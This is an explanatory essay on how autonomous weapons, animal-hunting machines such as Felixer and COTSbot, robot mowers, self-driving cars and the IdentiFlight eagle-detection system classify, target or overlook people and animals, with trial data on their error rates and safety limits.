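Fully autonomous attacks on people may well have taken place, but there is little public proof. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), armies increasingly build autonomous functions into their weapons, but public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports concern about weapons with varying levels of autonomy in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

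Some drones in Ukraine track a target and steer themselves over the last stretch, so that jamming cannot stop them, but a pilot first picks the target on a screen. A drone that searched an area and attacked whoever matched a target profile would select the target itself.

Activists cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflict zones, though not widely. The article gives no details that would let anyone verify this. The ICRC also calls autonomous weapons a reality, but it defines them as any weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. That includes guns that shoot down missiles, so its statement does not show that such weapons are being used against people.

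The most frequently cited case is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which it said was programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a person by itself on that occasion, or that one had killed anyone.

Outsiders may never be able to tell from video or wreckage whether a pilot or a program chose the target, because the explosion looks the same either way. The evidence is in the weapon's software and logs, which the army that fired it has little reason to publish.

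### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until the treaty's 2026 review conference to report. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) objected that this left three years with little chance of progress, when the UN and the ICRC had called for a finished treaty by 2026.

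The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but no decision on whether it should be binding. The experts' July draft, which the ICRC analysed in its working paper, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for testing in realistic conditions. The draft did not ban targeting people, and it no longer included an earlier clause restricting these weapons to military objectives by nature.

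Before the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press, but CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, among others, weakened the result. Early on 21 November the conference agreed on two more years of work. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

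Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and pointed out that a binding treaty is still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both have a point. The members have moved from discussing the weapons to drafting an instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028.

Supporters of a ban could write their own treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument, so a treaty might have enough support. But the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of the earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one too. For now, the law of armed conflict applies to every autonomous weapon, but no treaty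 specifically forbids a target profile that describes a person.

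## Machines built to hunt animals, and whether a person could be their prey

Several machines already use target profiles that describe animals. Weapons treaties do not cover such profiles. In the Australian desert, a solar-powered box sprays poison at anything with roughly the height, length and walking pace of a cat, and nobody approves each shot. Its designers chose the profile to exclude people, so the worry is that someone might match it by accident.

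Hunting machines kill, catch or consume the living things they are built to seek out. A machine that only kills pests can leave the bodies where they fall. One that catches animals needs a gripper or container of the right size to hold them. One that consumes organisms gets its energy from their bodies, which is the closest a machine comes to having prey.

The designer of a hunting machine has to define what counts as prey and what the machine does to it. A robot mower may injure a hedgehog, but it does not hunt hedgehogs, because nothing in its software seeks them out. What the machine does to its prey also affects how broad the category is likely to be. Poison costs money, so the owner of a machine that poisons pests has a reason to stop it firing at the wrong thing. A machine that uses what it collects as fuel can run longer if the category is broader.

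### Slugs, starfish and mosquitoes

In *SlugBot*, Kelly, Holland and Melhuish (2000) called their machine "a robotic predator". They argued that a truly autonomous robot should be able to find and use energy in the natural environment, as living things do. Their team at the University of the West of England (UWE) chose slugs as prey because they are plentiful, soft and slow.

UWE's *SlugBot* describes how the robot identified slugs. Its camera viewed the ground under red light, which makes plants look dark and slugs bright. Stones look bright too, so to tell them from slugs, the software drew a square around the largest bright patch, with sides as long as the patch, and measured how much of the square the patch filled. A slug 32 millimetres long and 6 wide fills at most 19 per cent of its square, while a round stone fills about 79 per cent. A small child's finger, 45 millimetres long and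 10 wide, would fill about 22 per cent, close to the figure for the slug. The software also had size limits, which might have excluded the finger, and a whole hand would have formed one larger patch.

In 2001 the prototype could find a plastic slug in the laboratory, ignore stones and "almost" collect what it found. UWE gives no error rate. The robot was meant to carry real slugs to a fixed station, which would ferment them and use a microbial fuel cell to make electricity, but work on a usable fuel cell had only just started. CHAP's *The future of slug control* describes a later, unrelated Slugbot that sprays slugs and does not use them as fuel.

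COTSbot, an underwater robot from Queensland University of Technology (QUT), kills crown-of-thorns starfish by injecting them with bile salts. The starfish eat the coral of the Great Barrier Reef. According to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, an early detector that looked for the starfish's spiky texture was about 65 per cent accurate. Some corals are also spiky, and the starfish often sit among them, so the developers switched to shape, structure and colour. In Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, Feras Dayoub, who worked on the robot, calls the new detection rate "outstanding" without giving a figure. Even a high detection rate would not show how often the robot mistakes something else for a starfish.

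Mosquito lasers have to identify a much smaller animal in flight. The best known is the Photonic Fence, from the American company Intellectual Ventures. As Patt, Makagon and colleagues (2024) describe it, the system compares an insect's outline, flight speed and other flight characteristics with those of the species it targets, and kills the insect with a low-power laser if they match. It can also use wingbeat frequency, which differs between species. The developers have shown that laser pulses can kill mosquitoes flying in a cage two metres away, but this did not test the classifier. It is much less clear how often such a system would kill harmless insects outdoors.

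### Felixer's field trials

The cat-killing box, called Felixer, has by far the best published figures. Feral cats prefer live prey to poisoned bait, so Felixer squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 onto a passing cat, which swallows the poison as it grooms.

*Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of Felixer with four laser beams. To trigger it, an animal has to break two activation beams at the same time without breaking either of two blocking beams, one above and one below. This limits targets to those between 230 and 460 millimetres high and more than 250 millimetres long, with more than 60 millimetres of clearance under the belly. The clearance rule excludes wombats, which are about the right size but have short legs. The software also checks how long the animal takes to move between the activation beams. If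 anything breaks the top beam, Felixer shuts down for 60 seconds, in case a tall animal then crouches.

The team disabled the firing mechanism in many of its tests, so the table counts everything Felixer classified as a target, whether or not it fired. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) describes the second trial. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which lasted 30 months.

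| Trial | Cats classified as targets | People classified as targets | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues | 54 of 66 (82%) | 0 of 269 | 21 of 218 wallabies, 11 of 62 poultry, 8 of 189 kangaroos, 2 of 25 dogs |
| Moseby and colleagues | 33 of 43 (77%) | 0 of a small number | None in 1,024 passes by animals, people and vehicles |
| Pedler and colleagues | 292 of 1,144 (26%) | 0 of 273 | 9 kangaroos, 1 bilby (a small marsupial), 1 tumbleweed |

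Felixer classified far fewer cats as targets in the third trial, probably because the manufacturer had made the software more cautious. For the first two years, the parks service also allowed only the device's most conservative setting, which fired at 20 to 23 per cent of passing cats. The standard setting fired at 40 to 43 per cent, but the error rate for kangaroos rose from 0.41 to 2.25 per cent, as usually happens when a decision threshold is lowered.

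A newer model, which classifies camera images with AI, fired at 44 per cent of cats and made no wrong shots in 601 nights. The older models, at their average rate, would have made about 1.4 wrong shots in that time, with roughly a one-in-four chance of making none. So the result is encouraging but does not yet show that the AI is safer.

Pedler and colleagues report that Felixer correctly rejected non-targets 99.93 per cent of the time. This figure makes the machine look more accurate than it is, because about two-thirds of the 17,425 recorded events were small rodents, vehicles or objects such as blowing debris, most of which look nothing like a cat. The share of shots fired at non-targets is more informative. Felixer fired 304 times, at 292 cats, one fox and 11 non-targets, so about one shot in 28 was a mistake.

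The results for people are better. Felixer made no errors in 542 human passes across the first and third trials. If it classified one human pass in 180 as a target, it would have had about a 95 per cent chance of making at least one such error in those trials. The true rate for people like those in the trials is therefore probably below one in 180, although the two trials used different versions of the machine.

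### A toddler crawling past the trap

Those people were at remote sites, and most were presumably adults on foot, who would break the top beam. A one-year-old on hands and knees is a much harder case. The child's back might be 30 centimetres off the ground and the top of the head a little over 40, so both would be below the top beam. The body is longer than 25 centimetres, with more than 6 centimetres of space under the belly.

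Speed might not distinguish a crawling baby from a cat or fox either. The figures in the first trial imply that the activation beams are about 25 centimetres apart, so a baby crawling at half a metre a second would take half a second to cross between them, within the quarter to six-tenths of a second that cats and foxes typically took. An arm or shin might prevent a shot, but only if it was positioned to break the lower blocking beam at the right moment.

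These measurements are rough, and nobody appears to have published a test with a crawling child or a realistic dummy. But Felixer has already mistaken other animals for targets when they were low to the ground. In the third trial, all nine kangaroos it fired at were moving slowly on all fours. In the first trial, it classified a large dog as a target after the dog crouched under the top beam. The 60-second shutdown would protect a crawling child only if an adult had just walked past.

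Felixer does nothing unless it finds a match for a cat, so a child could be safe even if the machine did not recognise a person at all. A car, by contrast, may drive on if it fails to recognise a child. The high miss rates for children in the pedestrian tests therefore do not imply a high risk from Felixer. The relevant figure would be how often a camera labels a crawling child "cat", which those tests did not measure.

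If Felixer did fire, the small dose would be the next safeguard. Read and colleagues used 12 milligrams of 1080, and put the LD50 for people, the dose expected to kill half of those who swallow it, at about 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An 18-kilogram child would therefore have to swallow three full doses to reach the LD50. But 18 kilograms is a typical weight for a five-year-old. For a 10-kilogram baby, the calculation is

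2 × 10 / 12 ≈ 1.7 doses

So one full dose is 60 per cent of the baby's LD50. This would probably make the child very ill and could kill some children, because the LD50 is the dose expected to kill half of those who receive it, and smaller doses can also be fatal. A later version used 8 milligrams, or 40 per cent. To get the full dose, the child would have to swallow nearly all the gel, because 1080 does not pass easily through skin. People do not groom themselves as cats do, but babies often put their hands in their mouths.

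The strongest safeguard in the first trial was distance from homes. The team put up warning signs and, to avoid poisoning pets, kept Felixers at least 5 kilometres from any home. The signs wouldn't protect a baby, but a baby is very unlikely to be crawling alone that far from a house. This protection would disappear if people used the machine near homes. Moseby and colleagues set a strict limit on wrong shots partly so that Felixers could be used on the edges of towns.

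Location matters so much because pet cats have the same shape and gait as feral cats, and no improvement in the sensors would reliably distinguish them. Read and colleagues mention a collar tag, then under development, that would switch off a nearby Felixer. The tag would protect only animals whose owners had fitted one, much as the tabs in Philip K. Dick's story protect only the people who wear them.

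### When a person can approve the shot

A person approving every shot would immediately recognise a crawling baby in the photograph. But Felixer has to fire before the cat walks past, which leaves no time for approval. It classifies a target in about 150 milliseconds and fires less than 40 milliseconds later. Mosquito lasers are also too fast for human approval. Optica's *Bug zapping lasers could add new weapon* puts the time from detecting the insect to killing it at less than 100 milliseconds.

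A starfish stays in place long enough for a robot to get a person's approval before injecting it. In COTSbot's early trials on the reef, researchers watched through the robot's cameras, checked each starfish it had identified and approved each injection. That would probably protect a diver whose knobbly glove the software had mistaken for a starfish. But once the robot had done well under supervision, the researchers let it inject without their approval while they monitored it. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* says the design needs no cable and minimal human interaction.

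There are good reasons to remove the reviewer. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so sending live images usually requires a cable. One of the inventors has also imagined fleets of up to 100 robots. If each robot found a possible starfish every minute, a single reviewer would have 0.6 seconds for each decision. Several reviewers could share the work, but reviewers also make mistakes, as the staff who confirmed the "gun" in Baltimore County did.

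According to Gizmodo Australia, COTSbot photographs anything it cannot definitively identify so that a person can check it later. This compromise needs no live connection, and the delay does little harm because a starfish that survives today can be injected next week. It protects the diver only if the software registers uncertainty about the glove, and classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

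### Limits on power, size and place

A laser that kills mosquitoes could not plausibly mistake a child for one, because a child is millions of times heavier and has no wings beating hundreds of times a second. A likelier accident is that the system correctly identifies a mosquito, fires at it, and hits the eye of a child behind it.

The Photonic Fence has a separate safety system that checks, before the laser fires, that no other organism is close enough to be harmed. The system has to detect the other organism but does not have to determine whether it is a child or a calf. *Chinese startup mass produces Photon Matrix laser mosquito killing device* reports that a home mosquito laser has a similar feature, a radar that shuts off the beam when it detects people or pets. That summary gives no test results. A sleeping baby would be a sensible test, because the radar might have little more than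 breathing to detect.

Limiting the laser's power protects people even when those checks fail. Patt and colleagues call the Photonic Fence's laser "retina-safe". The power limit may make it harder to kill mosquitoes efficiently. In earlier tests by the developers, visible light killed mosquitoes at much lower exposures than near-infrared, but the eye focuses visible light onto the retina. Longer infrared wavelengths do not reach the retina, though a strong enough beam can still burn the front of the eye.

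The size of an opening is an even simpler limit. A trap entrance 6 centimetres wide keeps an adult out whatever the classifier does, but a toddler's hand still fits, so the designer also has to put the dangerous part beyond a child's reach. SlugBot's gripper offered some similar protection because it could barely pick up a slug.

COTSbot's location limit protects people less well than Felixer's. The Engineer's *Robot to save barrier reef from starfish vandalism* reports that the robot works only within a metre of the seafloor. That keeps it away from swimmers at the surface, but not from a diver examining the coral. Operators could close the area to divers while the robot is working, but someone would have to enforce the closure.

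### The robot that supposedly ate corpses

Robotic Technology Inc.'s project overview, *EATR*, describes a military vehicle called the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot that would refuel itself by collecting plant material and burning it in an engine. The company called this "the equivalent of eating". In July 2009 several news outlets reported that the Pentagon was funding the robot and that it would feed on the dead.

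On 7 July its partner, Cyclone Power Technologies, announced progress on the engine. HeraldNet's *Web rumors of flesh eating robot test PR mettle* traces the story to the word "biomass" in that announcement, which people took to include bodies on a battlefield. Fox News, Fast Company and CNET repeated the claim without checking with the developer or Cyclone. Discover's *New Robot Would Fuel Itself on Grass, Wood, Human Corpses* even attributed the claim to the developers.

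The companies replied on 16 July that the robot was "strictly vegetarian", in a statement that Gizmodo's *Flesh Eating Robots Are Actually Vegetarian* reproduces. They said it would run on "twigs, grass clippings and wood chips" and pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime. Cyclone's chief executive, Harry Schoell, said he understood the public's concern about robots feeding on people, "but that is not our mission".

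This was a fair answer to the rumour, since nobody has produced evidence that the companies meant to use bodies as fuel. But it stated their intentions without explaining how the robot would tell a body from a log, and a law against desecration binds people but doesn't help a classifier recognise a body. The overview lists wood, grass and paper as suitable and rock, metal and glass as unsuitable, and doesn't mention animals or people. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* reported that the team still had to work out how EATR would distinguish plants from animals. A later article in the magazine listed animal matter among the things the software would reject.

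A good test for EATR would be a sniper lying motionless in a camouflage suit covered in grass and twigs. A sensor that detected plant material would be right, so the software would have to infer that a person was underneath. The planned infrared sensor might help, unless the suit hid most of the body's heat. The overview also proposed a robotic arm with a circular saw to cut fuel to size, so a narrow opening to the combustion chamber would not protect the sniper.

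The overview also describes a hypothetical case in which EATR comes across a rubbish skip by chance, learns that skips contain paper and cardboard, and starts to seek them out for fuel. A robot that could do this might come to treat things as fuel that its designers had never tested. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone built a complete EATR that foraged for itself, so neither this scenario nor the sniper scenario has been tested.

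### How a person could become quarry

There is no publicly documented case of a machine built to hunt animals classifying a person as prey and attacking them. The evidence is strongest for Felixer, which photographs and logs everything that triggers its sensors, so a shot at a person in one of its trials would probably have become known. Much less is publicly known about the other machines, and SlugBot and EATR apparently never hunted outdoors.

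A designer could deliberately make people the prey by writing a target profile that describes them, as with a sentry gun. A machine built to hunt animals would hurt a person by accident only if the person, or some part of them, matched the animal's profile in a place where the machine was working, the machine's action was strong enough to hurt them, and no person or safety system intervened in time. A crawling baby might match Felixer's target profile, but would hardly ever be near the machine while it stays in remote desert.

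These conditions can also fail together. Moving Felixers to the edge of a town would bring more babies and pets near them. If the machines' owners then chose a more cautious setting to protect the pets, the Felixers would miss more cats, and the owners might be tempted to switch back.

The size of the prey matters more than any of this. A dose that kills a 4-kilogram cat is small for an adult human, and a laser that kills a mosquito can be too weak to damage an eye. A machine built to kill wild boar would need enough force or poison to kill an animal as heavy as a person, and its target profile would have to include bodies as large as a crouching adult. Limits on dose, power and size would then offer people little protection, so their safety would depend on the classifier, where the machine was allowed to work, and whether somebody had to approve each shot.

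## Animals that machines overlook or misjudge

Robot mowers, cars and wind turbines accidentally kill many animals. Researchers have measured this most directly in gardens, where hedgehogs feed at night and some owners run their mowers after dark.

### Dead hedgehogs and 18 mowers

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models of robot mower on dead hedgehogs from Danish rescue centres. They sorted 70 uninjured carcasses into four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 grams to adults of about a kilogram. Each mower approached a carcass from every class in three positions: lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to the mower, and standing facing it. In most tests the mower started 3 metres away so it could reach full speed with its blades turning.

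No mower turned away before it touched a hedgehog, and that includes the models with ultrasonic sensors and the one with a camera. The 216 tests ended like this:

| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| Turned away before contact | 0 |
| Nudged or tipped the hedgehog, then turned away | 107 |
| Drove onto it without breaking the skin | 28 |
| Drove onto it and wounded it | 45 |
| Passed over a very small hedgehog and left no visible injury | 36 |

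The wounds ranged from small punctures to severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation. The 36 small hedgehogs escaped because they were lower than the blades. The team's figures imply that at least two models bumped into a dependent young hedgehog and turned back, so its statement that no model detected the dependent young seems slightly too strong.

Results varied widely between models. Gardena's Sileno Life wounded no hedgehogs, while Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 wounded them in eight of its nine counted tests. Mowers with fixed blades caused wounds in 27 of 50 tests, compared with 18 of 130 for those with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. But the fixed-blade tests involved only five models, so one bad design has a large effect on the total.

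Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, repeated the experiment with 19 models, most of them in a hall at the headquarters of the mower manufacturer Husqvarna. They analysed the 147 new tests in which they had measured the carcasses. After they allowed for differences between models, carcass height had a clear effect on injuries, but none of the technical features did. Carcasses about 7 centimetres high were the most likely to be wounded, probably because lower ones fit under the blades and taller ones hit the front of the machine.

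In one of the new tests, a mower turned away without touching the hedgehog, but when the team repeated the test, the same mower drove onto the hedgehog. The researchers suspect that the first time, the mower had detected something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test.

When researchers put live hedgehogs in front of a disarmed mower, the most common response, at 43 per cent, was to stand still with the snout tucked in. This protects the face from a fox but leaves the animal in the mower's path. A hedgehog could run away, since it can cover up to 50 metres in a minute and Husqvarna's mowers have top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute.

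### A crash test for mowers

Rasmussen and colleagues want manufacturers to test new mowers on dummy hedgehogs. They propose two sizes, one 7 centimetres high and one at least 10. Each dummy would stand on a coconut mat, 3 metres in front of the mower, for 60 runs, with 20 facing the mower and 20 turned partly to each side. A mower that damages a dummy even once would fail, while one that never does more than nudge or tip it could carry a label saying it is safe for hedgehogs.

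A mower that can't detect a hedgehog until it hits one would therefore pass the test. A slow mower with a sensitive bumper probably does no harm, and it needs no classifier. The number of runs matters more, because a mower that would wound one hedgehog in 40 still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 120 runs without wounding any.

The dummy was still in development when the proposal appeared in December 2023. The team hoped to add the test to the European safety standard for robot mowers once dummies had been shown to give the same results as real hedgehogs. Until then, it advised mowing only by day and checking the lawn first.

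### What rescue centres see

The carcass tests show what a mower can do to a hedgehog but not how often it happens. For *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, Berger (2023) collected reports of hedgehogs with cut injuries from 71 rescue centres and carers over 16 months. The reports covered 370 animals, a few of them found in earlier years. Carers or vets put down 115, another 60 died in care, and 120 survived. The fate of the other 75 was unknown. At least 47 per cent of all the animals therefore died, as did 59 per cent of those with a known outcome.

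Nobody knows how many of these injuries came from robot mowers, because string trimmers and other tools also cut hedgehogs. Berger compared how many freshly cut hedgehogs were found on each day of the week. German noise rules forbid most garden machines at night and on Sundays but exempt robot mowers, which are quiet. If the other machines caused most of the injuries, fewer freshly cut hedgehogs should be found on Sundays, but Berger found no such drop. This is only weak evidence that robot mowers were responsible, because just 121 of the wounds were fresh and the differences between days could have been due to chance.

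The count is also far from complete, because several large centres were too busy to take part and hedgehogs that die out of sight never reach a centre. At least 60 per cent of the animals in the study were found more than 12 hours after they were injured.

Campaigners have asked for a general ban on robotic mowing at night. Berger writes that all such efforts in Germany had failed by late 2023, partly because data on injuries were lacking. Cologne introduced its own night-time ban in 2024.

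### Why cars miss animals

A mower can rely on contact to detect a hedgehog, but a car has to detect an animal from far enough away to brake. Several things make this harder than detecting a person.

One reason machines overlook animals is a shortage of training images. A test car in a city films pedestrians all day but may go weeks without filming a deer, so its developers have few pictures of deer with which to train a classifier. In 2024 a Tesla owner shared dashboard video of his car hitting a deer at high speed without braking. He said that Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, was on. Two engineering experts interviewed for Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* thought that Tesla might not have trained its software on enough images of deer from that angle. One of them, Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois, added that a grey deer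 on grey tarmac gives the software few features to work with.

Machines can also miss an animal because it is small. At the distance where a 1.75-metre adult is 50 pixels tall in a camera image, a cat 25 centimetres high is about seven pixels tall. Lidar beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart vertically are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so only one or two of them will hit the cat. A low body is also easy to confuse with the road surface, and close to the car it can be below the sensors' view.

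Radar can detect an obstacle in the dark and measure its distance, but Popular Science reports that it cannot distinguish an old tyre from a living animal. This limitation did not cause the Tesla collision, because Tesla had stopped using radar. Radar might even have helped, since a car should brake for a deer even if its software cannot identify it. Smaller obstacles are more of a problem, because a car that braked hard for everything the size of a cat would also brake for branches and lumps of snow.

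### The cat under the Waymo

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco ran over and killed KitKat, a cat that had lived for six years at a shop on 16th Street. Waymo said that its car had stopped for passengers and that a cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

According to Mission Local (2025), however, the shop's security video shows that KitKat was under the car, near its front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car left. A woman crouched by the wheel and tried to get him out. Within seconds of her stepping back, the car drove over his hindquarters as he moved towards the pavement. "Darted" might describe that last movement, but he had gone under the car well before it pulled away. Waymo later said it had left the woman out of its account so that she would not feel blamed.

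It is unclear from either statement whether the car's sensors detected the cat, and Waymo did not answer Mission Local's request to see the onboard video. Missy Cummings, who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks the car lacked object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. She said that autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory". That is too broad, because tracking software does store earlier positions, as Uber's did until an object's label changed. But she could well be right about a cat that has gone under the car.

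Without the sensor data, we also cannot rule out that the software never detected KitKat, or that it detected him and predicted that he would move away. Better cameras might fix a failure to detect him, but not the other two errors. A rule that the car must not move until an animal last detected beside its wheels has reappeared would deal with both, though the car would sometimes have to wait a long time. A human driver could not have seen under the car either, but might have wondered why the woman was kneeling next to it.

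The same blind spot injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, when another car threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco, the other expert Popular Science interviewed, said the robotaxi had no camera underneath and nobody had thought this could happen.

Waymo's cars have also hit dogs. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023) reports a death in San Francisco in May 2023. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* mentions a small unleashed dog that a Waymo struck after KitKat's death. These cases do not show that robotaxis are worse for animals than human drivers. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, cars kill hundreds of animals in the city each year, and the animal-control agency had the bodies of 12 cats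 in its cooler that week. A fair comparison would need deaths per mile, which the city does not track.

### The kangaroo that seemed to jump away

Small animals are hard to detect, but Volvo's animal detection system also had trouble in Australia with kangaroos, which can be as tall as a man. Volvo had developed the system with moose in mind. Drivers in Sweden hit about 20 moose a day, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). The software relied on the ground to judge an animal's distance, so it misjudged kangaroos in mid-hop, when they don't have at least some feet on the ground as moose do.

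The method is simple geometry. If a camera is at height h above a flat road, and the line from the camera to an animal's feet slopes down at an angle θ, the animal's distance is

d = h / tan θ

This works only if the feet are on the road. When they are at height j, the line of sight passes beneath them and meets the road further on, and the software calculates

d′ = d × h / (h − j)

Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres up and a kangaroo 30 metres away jumps half a metre. Its calculated distance becomes 30 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 47 metres, then returns to 30 when it lands. If the kangaroo rose in a quarter of a second, it would appear to be moving away at roughly 150 mph. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, described the same effect in an ABC report, saying that a kangaroo looks further away in mid-air and closer when it lands. Boxall (2017) passed the report on to a mailing list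 in *Driverless cars*.

A sensor that measures distance directly should not have this problem, because the time an echo takes to return does not depend on where an animal's feet are. Volvo's system had radar as well as a camera, and Pickett's explanation does not account for why the radar did not correct the error. Perhaps the software needed the camera to identify the animal before using either measurement.

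*KANGAROO CONFUSION BLIGHTS SELF-DRIVING CARS*, a 2018 article from the Australian trade body VASA, reports that Volvo expected to have dealt with the problem by 2020. It also quotes the head of a simulation company, who suggested training the software on simulated kangaroos. Volvo does not seem to have published any test of how well its later cars detect real kangaroos.

### Stopping turbines for eagles

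Some machines classify animals to protect them. IdentiFlight, a system from the American company Boulder Imaging, watches for eagles at wind farms and signals turbines to stop when an eagle comes too close. *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines* describes towers that each carry eight fixed cameras, which detect anything that moves. Another camera then turns towards the moving object, estimates its distance and takes ten photographs a second. Software classifies the photographs as eagle or not.

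The American Wind Wildlife Institute's *Technology Innovation Program Test of Identiflight* (2018) compared four of these units with four human observers at a wind farm in Wyoming. IdentiFlight detected 96 per cent of the birds that the people detected, and the people detected only 17 per cent of the birds that IdentiFlight did. Among birds that both had detected, IdentiFlight correctly classified over 90 per cent of the eagles, against about 70 per cent for the observers. But it also labelled around 30 per cent of the other birds as eagles, and the observers only about 2 per cent. The developers had deliberately made it choose "eagle" when in doubt. (The institute calls the test independent, though IdentiFlight's maker was among those that helped to pay for it.)

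Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, recorded a year of IdentiFlight's shutdown orders in California without carrying them out. The system correctly classified 77 per cent of the eagle records and 85 per cent of the rest. Yet it issued 5,439 orders for things that were not eagles and only 850 for eagles, because ravens vastly outnumber eagles there. Only 13 orders were for an eagle that then entered the space swept by the blades.

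The software changed several times during the year, and the two errors moved in opposite directions:

| Version | Eagle records missed | Other records labelled "eagle" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 15% |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% |
| Upgraded neural network | 10% | 16% |

The first neural network raised far fewer false alarms, but the share of eagle records it missed was more than three times as high.

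The orders to stop took up little running time, even though six in seven were wrong. They lasted less than four minutes on average. All the orders, right and wrong, added up to about 355 hours across 21 turbines, or 0.2 per cent of a year's running time. The actual losses would be higher, because turbines take time to restart and repeated stops wear out machinery. At the Cattle Hill wind farm in Tasmania, the operator puts lost generation at less than 1 per cent, according to RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths*.

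The number of eagles the system saves is less certain. McClure, Roleck and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, reported that it cut the death rate at a Wyoming site by 82 per cent relative to a neighbouring site without it. Much of that figure reflects a 113 per cent rise in deaths at the neighbouring site; deaths at the site with IdentiFlight fell by 63 per cent, according to The Peregrine Fund's *Research shows IdentiFlight camera technology greatly reduces wind turbine eagle fatalities*. If deaths would otherwise have risen by as much at both sites, those at the IdentiFlight site were 17 per cent (0.37 / 2.13) of what they would have been.

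Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, objected that the rise would not necessarily be the same at both sites, and that one year with the system was too short because deaths vary so much from year to year. They estimated a 50 per cent reduction in deaths, with a range from an 89 per cent fall to a 159 per cent increase. McClure's team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* (2023) that the critics had left out the comparison site and added carcasses found outside the regular searches.

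After collecting more data, McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022) put the reduction in eagle deaths at 85 per cent, with a range of 12 to 100, in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*. This is decent evidence that the system helped at that site, but the range is too wide to show whether it saved nearly all the eagles or only a few. Claims of perfect protection deserve particular caution. In 2025 the operator of Cattle Hill said that no eagle had died there for more than a year and a half, but a compliance report later recorded that a turbine had killed one in October 2024.

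### Finding fawns before mowing

A roe deer fawn spends its first weeks lying still in long grass while its mother feeds elsewhere. Like the hedgehog's defence, this protects it from predators but not from mowers. The driver of a tractor-drawn mower can't see the fawn in time to stop, so farmers and volunteers search meadows with thermal drones before mowing.

Drone crews searching for fawns before mowing usually fly around dawn, when the grass is still cool. A fawn whose coat has a surface temperature of 20 °C radiates about 64 W/m² more than grass at 8 °C. That difference disappears once the sun has warmed the grass to 20 °C, and by then the crew also has to check warm stones and molehills. When the camera shows a warm patch, someone walks over and, if it is a fawn, carries it to the edge of the field or covers it with a box until the mowing is done.

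Difficulty telling species apart spoiled thermal drone counts of roe deer in Austria, but it hardly matters in a search for fawns in a meadow. A false alarm only means a walk across the field, and a hare is worth moving too. Missing a fawn is the serious error. Thick grass can hide one even at dawn, so a drone search that detects nothing does not prove that the meadow is empty.

### How much sparing an animal should cost

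Many of these animals could be protected with little inconvenience to people. KitKat needed the car to wait a little longer, and most hedgehogs would be safe if owners mowed by day. The decision is harder when saving an animal endangers people. Mitra gives the example of a foam cooler that falls onto a busy motorway in front of a self-driving car. If the car brakes hard, whether for the cooler or for a cat, a driver following too closely may hit it from behind.

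Any rule for braking implies a value for the animal, whether or not its designers have discussed one. Let p be the chance that braking saves the animal and q the chance that it seriously injures a person, and let V and H be the weights that the designers give to those two harms. Braking makes sense if

pV > qH, or V / H > q / p

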